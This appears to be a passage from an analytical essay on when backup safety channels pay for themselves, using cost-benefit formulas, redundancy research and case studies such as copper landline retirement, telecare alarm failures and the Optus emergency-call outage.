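Few public figures exist for the cost of a whole backup. After the 2022 Rogers outage, the company's chief executive, Tony Staffieri, told a parliamentary committee that separating its mobile and home-service networks would cost at least C$250 million, or about C$21 for each of the 12 million customers affected. Rogers credited customers with about C$150 million for the outage. If such an outage happened once in 20 years, avoiding those credits would not pay for the separation. But the credits exclude most of the losses to other people, including those who could not reach 9-1-1, so an owner who counts only its own losses will buy too few backups.

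### When a backup pays for itself

A simple formula gives the yearly value of a fallback channel:

value = *D* × *p* × *s* × *L* − *C*

where *D* is the number of demands per year, *p* the probability that the primary channel fails, *s* the probability that the fallback then works, *L* the loss it avoids and *C* its yearly cost. Shared causes (the β of the beta-factor model) reduce *s*.

Suppose the plant has one leak a year, the summariser and the operator fail to give a warning on 8 per cent of leaks, and the wired bells then work 99 per cent of the time. One unannounced leak in 50 kills somebody. If the plant puts the cost of a death at $10 million, the average unannounced leak costs $200,000, and the bells are worth

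1 × 0.08 × 0.99 × $200,000 − $6,000 ≈ $9,800 a year

A better primary channel changes the answer:

| Primary fails on | Loss avoided per year | Value after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 8% of leaks | $15,800 | $9,800 |
| 3% | $5,900 | −$100 |
| 1% | $2,000 | −$4,000 |
| 0.1% | $200 | −$5,800 |

The break-even point is *p* = *C* / (*D* × *s* × *L*), or about 3 per cent. On these figures, the plant should spend the $6,000 on something else if the primary channel reliably does better than that.

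Better software alone may not be enough to reach that point, because the operator still fails on 5 per cent of leaks. Even if the summariser never omitted an alarm, operator failures and detector faults together would make the primary channel fail on about 6 per cent of leaks, and the bells would still be worth having. To lower that rate further, the software would have to sound a warning in the compressor building without waiting for the operator.

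Improving the primary also tends to lower *s*. Suppose a dead electrical panel disables both channels on one leak in 1,000. If the primary fails on 8 per cent of leaks, the panel causes only about 1 per cent of those failures. If improvements cut the primary's failure rate to 0.2 per cent, the panel causes half of the remaining failures, and the bells can help with only the other half.

### Rare disasters and uncertain failure rates

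An average based on ordinary leaks can leave out most of the expected loss. If one unannounced leak in 10,000 leads to an explosion that costs $5 billion, that adds $500,000 to the average loss and lowers the break-even failure rate from 3 per cent to about 0.9 per cent. The plant will probably never have such an explosion, so its records would not include the cost. The company might also go bankrupt before paying $5 billion, which is a good reason for regulators to require some backups that owners would not choose to buy.

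If the primary's failure rate *p* is uncertain, the owner should use the average of its possible values, weighted by likelihood, rather than the most likely value, because the formula is proportional to *p*. For example, engineers may be 90 per cent sure that a new model will bring the failure rate down to 1 per cent, but see a 10 per cent chance that it will miss 30 per cent of real leaks because the tests left out some circumstances. The average is 3.9 per cent, so the bells are still worth keeping, even without counting the explosion.

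Testing can sometimes settle the question. By the 3/*p* rule for failure-free tests, about 100 realistic test leaks without a failure would rule out a failure rate of 3 per cent, and about 350 would rule out 0.9 per cent. Until then, keeping the bells for another year costs at most $6,000, and removing them may be hard to reverse.

This reasoning could justify almost any backup if the imagined disaster were large enough. An owner should therefore ask for evidence, such as accident records from similar plants, and count rare disasters the same way when considering other uses of the money.

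### Missed trips and false ones

An owner with two channels that can shut down a plant has to decide whether one of them is enough to act. Let each channel miss a demand with probability *p* and cause *f* spurious trips a year, and let a false signal last *τ* years on average before someone finds and repairs the fault. If the channels fail independently:

either can trip: missed = *p*², spurious = 2*f*

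both must agree: missed ≈ 2*p*, spurious ≈ 2*f*²*τ*

The table uses example figures from PTQ (2024), a trade magazine for oil refiners. The last column adds invented costs for a plant that needs a trip once in ten years and loses $50 million if that trip fails and $500,000 for each unnecessary trip.

| Arrangement | Probability of a missed trip | Spurious trips per year | Expected loss per year |
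|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.01 | $55,000 |
| Two, either can trip | 0.00013 | 0.02 | $10,700 |
| Two, both must agree | 0.02 | 0.0001 | $100,000 |
| Three, any two must agree | 0.0004 | 0.0003 | $2,200 |

The third row is the worst of the four here because a missed trip costs much more than a spurious one. Three channels do best, and the third channel is worth buying if it costs less than about $8,500 a year. Instrumentation Tools' *2oo3 Voting Architecture* describes the three-channel arrangement as the most complex and costly but still very popular. Failures that hit several channels at once would make the real figures worse.

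An AI channel may raise many more false alarms than a relay. If a model that looks for early signs of trouble raises two false alarms a year and can shut down the plant by itself, the unnecessary shutdowns cost $1 million a year. It would be better for the model to alert a person.

Letting the AI cancel the relay's false alarms, though more tempting, means that both must detect a leak before anything happens. If the relay misses 1 per cent of leaks and the AI wrongly cancels 2 per cent of the real alarms, the pair misses about 3 per cent, three times as many as the relay alone. The Airbus A340 that ran short of fuel in two engines had a similar weakness, because its warning computer could ignore the separate low-fuel device.

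The choice also affects what an intruder who controls one channel can do. The intruder can cause a shutdown if either channel can trip the plant alone, or prevent a shutdown if both must agree.

### Safeguards that caused accidents

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argues that adding warnings and safeguards can't make some technologies safe. Accidents are bound to happen when a system's parts interact in ways nobody planned and are so tightly linked that trouble spreads before people understand it. Safeguards add parts and interactions, and can create new kinds of accident.

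Safety features and tests of backup systems have contributed to accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that the builders had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until the backup generators started. The test helped cause the disaster, although the reactor's unstable design and the protections that operators had switched off were also to blame.

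Neither case is a strong argument against a bell with its own wires and battery. The zirconium was inside the reactor, where a loose piece could block the coolant, but a broken bell can't damage the compressor. Perrow's argument applies better to automatic switches and voting logic, which have to be connected to the equipment they protect.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find the argument about redundancy compelling but Perrow's conclusion too pessimistic, because engineers have other ways to make a system safer. They rank redundancy and protection systems "among the least effective and the most costly approaches to designing for safety", and prefer to remove the hazard. The chemical plant might be able to move its compressor into the open air, where leaking gas disperses, and keep people away from it. The plant should consider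 this first, because it could save more lives than any alarm. Dulac and colleagues also point out that a ship can carry lifeboats even if nobody has predicted every way it might sink, which is a good argument for a simple evacuation bell.

### Relying too much on the backup

In 2004, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that hiring more guards could make nuclear sites less secure. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* gives three reasons. Added parts can interact and make the whole system fail, as when an extra guard is a thief's accomplice. People who share a task may each leave it to the others. And people who feel safer may take more risks.

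An airliner that left Miami in 1983 shows the second effect. Mechanics were used to receiving oil plugs with the seals already on, so they did not check, and they fitted plugs without seals on all three engines. All three lost oil, but the crew restarted one engine and landed. To guard against such mistakes, airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across wide oceans must have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine (Downer, 2009, *When Failure is an Option*).

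The 1986 Challenger disaster is an example of the third effect. NASA had long known about problems with the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, but each joint had a second ring behind the first. Confidence in the second ring contributed to the decision to launch in cold weather, and both rings in one joint failed.

If a backup works with probability *s* when the primary fails, its benefit is cancelled once people expose themselves to 1/(1 − *s*) times as much danger. For bells that work 99 per cent of the time, that is 100 times as much, which is hard to imagine. But if the bells actually work only half the time, a plant loses the whole benefit by doubling the number of people in the building. Overconfidence is therefore most dangerous when the backup is poor, as Challenger's second O-ring was in the cold.

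The evidence on guards is limited. A computer simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about failures that affect the whole system. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn found some evidence, partly from interviews with guards, that extra security after the 2001 terrorist attacks had unwanted side effects at some American nuclear plants. But Bunn notes that such arguments only show that managers need to think carefully about the number of guards. More guards could still make a site much safer.

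### Counting backups as proof

Downer accepts that redundancy makes machines more reliable, but objects to treating it as proof of how reliable they are. When engineers multiply the failure probabilities of redundant parts, the result can look like a measurement, although nobody has measured whether the parts fail independently.

Confidence in backups has left people unprepared for losing all of them. In June 1982, volcanic ash clogged and stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. The industry had considered the loss of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The crew restarted the engines after the aircraft sank below the ash cloud. In 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded, and shrapnel cut all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems. Nobody had trained the crew for this failure, which the industry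 thought impossible.

Downer also gives an example in which extra engines make an aircraft less safe. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, one in ten of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft, and the aircraft can fly on one engine. It crashes if any engine explodes or if all of them fail. With *n* engines, the probability of a crash is

1 − (0.99ⁿ − 0.09ⁿ)

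which is 2.8 per cent for two engines and 3.9 per cent for four. The extra engines make it less likely that all will fail but more likely that one will explode. Boeing argued along similar lines, with very different probabilities, that its 777 was safer with two engines.

Aircraft have nevertheless proved about as safe as regulators predicted. Downer attributes this largely to regulators' long experience with earlier aircraft of similar design. Alarm software built on language models has no comparable history. If a plant multiplies the software's failure rate by that of a backup bell to estimate the chance that both fail, it has much less evidence to check the estimate against.

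### Spending the money on AI instead

A backup is useful only when the primary fails, whereas better AI can help every day. Better AI may also prevent some of the events that would require a backup. NEI reported in a 2018 briefing to the nuclear regulator that disturbances at American plants had fallen significantly after they introduced digital controls, mostly outside the safety systems. Suppose AI at the chemical plant spots failing seals early and halves the number of leaks. That saves about $8,000 a year in unannounced leaks and halves the benefit of the bells to about $7,900, just above their cost.

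The argument is stronger for defence against hackers, because people may respond too slowly. Townsend's *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (2026) describes laboratory tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen in which AI models achieved every objective in eight attack scenarios. The models got from the edge of a company's network to its industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. In August 2026, more than 100 technology, security and financial firms called for giving operators of essential services wider access to defensive AI, according to IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026).

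*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published by the OT Cyber Coalition in November 2026, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. OT (operational technology) means the systems that control physical equipment. The report makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration on basic security, AI-enabled defence, and resilience during disruption. The coalition represents companies that sell industrial security, so it has an interest in spending on it, but the report does not treat defensive AI as a substitute for being able to keep operating after an attack.

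Any of this may be hard to do on old equipment. In The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), John Strand, who owns a security company, calls the coalition's advice great but 15 or 20 years late. He says many old systems are hard to replace, and operators can't isolate some of them without causing serious problems. A small utility with such equipment may gain more from fixing its passwords than from an AI defence or a new backup.

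The value formula can help compare the options. Suppose a water company faces an attack that would disable its controls once in ten years and cost it $5 million each time. An AI defence that stops 80 per cent of such attacks saves an average of $400,000 a year. Manual controls and trained staff that prevent the loss 60 per cent of the time save $300,000. If each option costs $100,000 a year, the company should buy the AI defence first. The manual fallback would then save only another $60,000 a year, which is less than it costs.

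But if the defence really stops only 40 per cent of attacks, the fallback saves another $180,000 and is well worth buying. The fallback breaks even when the defence stops two-thirds of attacks. Attackers keep changing their methods, so a defence that exceeds that rate in this year's tests may fall below it next year.

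## How backup equipment and services disappear

A plant or phone company can lose a backup without anyone deciding that it no longer needs one. The chemical plant's managers might remove the gas bell to save money, because nobody has needed it in ten years. A contractor might move the bell's signal onto the network that the alarm software uses. The detector might wear out, and the only replacement on sale might use a neural network to clean up its readings. In all three cases, the emergency plan could still list a bell that works without the software.

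### Why copper phone lines work in a power cut

Batteries and generators at the telephone exchange send a small current down a copper line, so a plain corded phone works even when the house has no electricity. A digital line needs a powered box in the home, so it stops working in a power cut unless the box has a battery.

Many alarms also use copper lines. A telecare alarm is a pendant or button that an older or disabled person presses to reach a call centre, and older models send their signals as tones down the phone line. *Closing the Gaps*, an article by the British consumer group Which?, estimates that about 1.8 million British households have telecare. Digital lines can garble the tones. Estimates of the failure rate for calls from older alarms on digital lines are mostly between 2.3 and 5 per cent, with 11.5 per cent in some cases. Nobody has published comparable figures for the same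 alarms on copper, so it is unclear how much of this failure rate is new. Many alarms redial after a failed call, which helps with a brief fault but not with a line that garbles the tones every time.

### Britain's switch-off

Shaw (2026) reports in *Openreach Sets Landline Phone Switch-Off for January 31, 2027* that Openreach, which runs most of Britain's phone lines, plans to switch off the old network on that date with no further extension. The industry originally aimed for the end of 2025. According to Which?, about 5.2 million homes were still on the old network in December 2024.

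Two people died in 2023, in June and November, when their telecare alarms failed after a move to digital lines. The government then had phone companies stop moving customers without their consent until protections improved. Ofcom (2025), the communications regulator, fined Virgin Media £23.8 million for its conduct between August 2022 and December 2023. The company had failed to identify many telecare users and, although it knew the risks, disconnected those who did not respond to its messages about the move. Thousands of people had alarms that could not reach a call centre. Neither Ofcom nor the company has given an exact number, according to the BBC's *Virgin Media fined £24m for leaving vulnerable customers 'at risk of harm'*.

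A telecare user whose line has changed may not know that anything is wrong, because the pendant still lights up and most test calls go through. Phone companies can compare their customer lists with those of the alarm call centres, but this check misses people who bought an alarm that rings a relative. Which? also found that three of the seven largest telecare providers were still selling the older type of alarm.

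Ofcom's guidance asks phone companies to give customers who depend on a landline a way to call for help during at least the first hour of a power cut. That covers most power cuts, but Storm Arwen cut off about a million British homes in November 2021, and nearly 4,000 of them waited more than a week for power. Openreach has been testing an emergency voice line for use after the analogue phone network is switched off in 2027 (Jackson, 2026, *Openreach Pilot Emergency UK Phone Lines for 2027 Analogue Switch-Off*).

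### Copper lines in the United States

AT&T says only 1 per cent of its eligible customers still use copper phone lines. It has ended copper service at more than 1.3 million locations and plans to replace most of the network by the end of 2029, according to *AT&T Says Just 1% of Eligible Customers Still Use Copper Voice Lines* (Keith, 2026).

In the United States, the FCC's *Ensuring Continuity of 911 Communications* (2015) required companies to offer customers a backup battery that lasted 8 hours, and later one that lasted 24, but customers who wanted one had to pay for it. In 2016 consumer advocates asked the FCC to make batteries compulsory at customers' expense, and it refused, calling them a matter of consumer choice. The duty to offer a battery ended on 1 September 2025, according to the expiry date in FindLaw's *Backup power obligations*.

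A rule requiring replacement services to work with older home alarms and medical monitors also expired in 2025. The alarm industry told the FCC that five million installed alarm panels still dialled over phone lines. In *Reducing Barriers to Network Improvements and Service Changes* (2026), the FCC declined to adopt a new compatibility rule, partly because manufacturers had known about the expiry date for almost a decade. The same order lets a company qualify for fast approval to end copper service if, for example, mobile coverage reaches every location in the area. Approval is automatic on the 31st day unless the FCC intervenes. In September, the FCC removed a Verizon application covering nine states from automatic approval, according to *FCC Hits Pause on Verizon's Copper Retirement Plan* (Hearn, 2026).

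California has resisted with "carrier of last resort" rules that oblige AT&T to keep offering basic phone service. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), which opposes the rules, explains that the state won't accept mobile service as a substitute until it sets quality standards for it, which it has not done. In June the FCC approved AT&T's request to end copper service at more than 184,000 locations in California, and on 20 November it overrode the state approvals AT&T still needed. The FCC left the rest of the state's rules in force, and AT&T has proposed ending the copper service on or after 1 June 2027, according to Slashdot's *FCC Backs AT&T's Plan To Remove Copper Landlines In California* (2026). California has since sued the FCC, as Neenan (2026) reports in *California Sues FCC Over Copper Preemption Order*.

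### AM and FM radio

A battery-powered radio can receive warnings when phones and the internet are down, and most cars have a radio that runs on the car's large battery. FEMA, the American emergency agency, supports 77 radio stations, many of them AM, that have their own generators and can together reach about 90 per cent of the population. But electric motors interfere with AM reception, and by 2023 eight of 20 carmakers had dropped AM from their electric cars, according to a survey by Senator Edward Markey.

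The AM Radio for Every Vehicle Act would require an AM receiver in every new car at no extra charge. By September 2025, committees in both houses of Congress had approved it. Carmakers cite an estimate that shielding electric cars against interference with AM reception would cost $3.8 billion over seven years. The consumer electronics industry points to its survey after a national alert test in October 2023, in which 95 per cent of those who noticed the alert got it on a phone and 1 per cent on AM radio. Because the phone network was working during the test, the survey is good evidence about ordinary days but little evidence about AM's value as a backup.

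Switzerland's experience with FM radio shows that a withdrawal can be reversed. Its public broadcaster turned off FM at the end of 2024 and lost listeners, and private stations were due to follow by the end of 2026. In December 2025, parliament voted to let FM continue. This was practical because private stations were still transmitting and millions of people still had FM receivers. Bringing AM back to cars in the United States would be much slower, since the average car there is more than 12 years old.

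### The Optus emergency-call failure

On 18 September 2025, the Australian phone company Optus upgraded a firewall, and for about 14 hours roughly three-quarters of emergency calls from its customers in several states and territories failed. In all, 455 calls did not get through, and at least two people died after calls for help failed. Optus's monitoring raised no alarm because ordinary calls still worked, so the company learned of the problem from customers.

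As in Canada, phones that can't place an emergency call on their own network are supposed to use a competitor's. An independent review commissioned by Optus and led by Kerry Schott found that only some phones switched, depending partly on the model.

The backup was still there, but phones would switch to it only if they detected that Optus's network had failed. They did not, because Optus's masts were transmitting normally, as Rogers's had been in 2022. After an earlier Optus outage, in 2023, a government review had recommended that masts stop transmitting if they lose contact with the core network, so that phones look for another network. That would not have helped in 2025, because the masts had not lost contact with the core.

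Shutting down one network can also break a backup on another. In October 2025, Australian carriers warned that about 70 older Samsung models could not make emergency calls when only Vodafone's network was in reach. The phones would try to use Vodafone's 3G service, which had closed. Owners could make ordinary calls every day without discovering the fault.

### AI that arrives in an update

A plant that checks a product for learned components before buying it can still get them later in an update. Updates to Notepad, Windows' plain text editor, added AI tools for rewriting and summarising text. In 2025 Microsoft also began automatically installing its Copilot AI app on many computers that had its office programs, though company administrators could block it.

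Customers may not know they can refuse an AI feature. When Microsoft added Copilot to its office software subscriptions for households and raised the price, it kept a cheaper plan without the AI. Australia's consumer regulator sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft had not properly told roughly 2.7 million subscribers about this plan, which appeared only when they started to cancel. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds.

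Emerson's Ovation system, which controls power stations and water plants, gained an adviser based on generative AI in version 4.0.

Most of these features do not remove a fallback. Notepad still records what a person types, and an operator can ignore an AI adviser. The danger is greater when a learned component processes a signal before anyone can act on it, as it would in a gas detector that uses a neural network to decide which readings are noise. So far, this concern is based on how products are changing, not on known accidents. A plant can protect itself fairly cheaply by turning off automatic updates on its backup equipment, storing a few spare detectors of the old type, and requiring suppliers to tell it before they add any learned component.

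### Who saves and who loses

An owner who removes a backup saves money every year, while the resulting losses are rare and usually fall on someone else. Suppose a phone company has 100,000 copper customers left and spends $300 a year on each, or $30 million in total. If it removes the copper lines, suppose ten of these customers a year have an emergency during a power cut when only copper would have worked, and two of them die as a result. If each death is valued at $10 million, the yearly loss is $20 million. Batteries for the digital lines would cost $5 million a year and prevent 80 per cent of that loss.

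| Choice | Company saves | Customers lose | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the copper | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Remove it, no batteries | $30 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| Remove it, supply batteries | $25 million | $4 million | $21 million |

In this invented example, removing the copper and supplying batteries is best overall, but the company does better if it doesn't supply them. Regulation is therefore often justified in making the owner pay for a good replacement, and only sometimes in making it keep the old equipment.

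The people who lose the backup are also few, and so easy to overlook. A company can truthfully say that 99 per cent of its customers have stopped using the old service, but the remaining 1 per cent may include many of the people with an old medical alarm or no mobile signal.

### The owners' reply

Phone companies say the old networks have become poor backups. Ofcom agrees that Britain's network is past its intended lifespan and increasingly unreliable. Spare parts are hard to find, and the engineers who know the equipment are retiring. In the United States, the FCC dealt with only one line retirement caused by copper theft between 1996 and 2021, but such cases have become more common since. Copper is also more vulnerable to flooding than fibre, and a company can restore mobile service with a portable mast faster than it can repair cables. AT&T spends $1 billion a year on its copper network,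 which it told a court uses more than 100 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year (AT&T, 2026).

Much of this is convincing. A line that the company takes weeks to repair is not a backup, and forcing an owner to keep it may only mean that a plan still lists it.

A channel that fails more often than another can still be the better backup. If a copper line is out of order 3 per cent of the time and a digital line 1 per cent, the digital line gives better everyday service. But in a long power cut, a digital line without a battery does not work at all, while the copper line still works about 97 per cent of the time, unless a storm that cut the power also brought down the line.

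The same distinction weakens the FCC's argument for accepting mobile service as a replacement. The FCC noted that about 76 per cent of American adults live in homes with only mobile phones. That shows people are happy to use a mobile as their main phone, but not that it will work in a disaster. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, objected that mobile networks become congested in emergencies and that companies exaggerate their coverage. The FCC declined to require further checks and relies on its national coverage map instead.

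### Which remedies work

A legal duty can keep a service going. California's rules have delayed the end of copper service there, although the federal order shows how another authority can remove such a duty. Another weakness is a fixed end date. The expired American rules on batteries and alarms had theirs set years in advance, when nobody could know how many people would still need protection. A better duty would last until tests show that the replacement works. It would also specify the function rather than the technology, for example by requiring that customers can call for help throughout the first 24 hours of a power cut. The company could then choose copper, batteries or something better.

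Fines have a mixed record. After its fine, Virgin Media could show that it had contacted 42,991 telecare customers to help them move and had stopped disconnecting people who did not respond. But Optus paid a A$12 million penalty in 2024 because more than 2,000 people could not make emergency calls during its 2023 outage, and it had another serious failure within a year. Regular inspection may do more, because it can find a weakness before anyone is hurt. Telecompaper's *Ofcom secures telecare customer commitments from BT* reports that Ofcom's monitoring in 2026 found that BT's staff could make mistakes when checking whether customers had telecare, and that BT agreed to improve its protections.

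Owners can also check for shared dependencies at every change, but checking on paper is not enough. The Optus upgrade followed others in the same series that had gone smoothly, as the early phases had at Rogers. A few test calls to the emergency number in each affected area would probably have exposed the fault immediately. If three-quarters of calls were failing independently, there was a 99.6 per cent chance that at least one of four test calls would fail. The gas bell likewise needs a test with real gas after any change to the power, network or detectors.

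Publishing test results puts pressure on owners who would otherwise neglect a backup. The FCC publishes the results of national tests of broadcast alerts. In 2019 and 2021 it tested the relay of alerts from station to station without the internet. The share of broadcasters and cable companies that received the alert rose from 82.5 per cent in 2019 to 89.3 per cent in 2021. There was no comparison group, so publication may not be the reason for the rise, but without the tests nobody would have known that more than one in six missed the 2019 alert.

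A right to a human alternative protects a different kind of backup, trained staff. The EU's data protection law lets people ask for a person to review certain important decisions made entirely by computer. Spain passed a law in December 2025 that gives customers of large companies and essential services the right to speak to a person, with a year for companies to adapt. It is too early to say how well this works. The right may be useful as a fallback partly because ordinary calls give companies a reason to keep trained staff at work every day. But like Waymo's remote assistants, those staff may be too few when everyone needs them at once.
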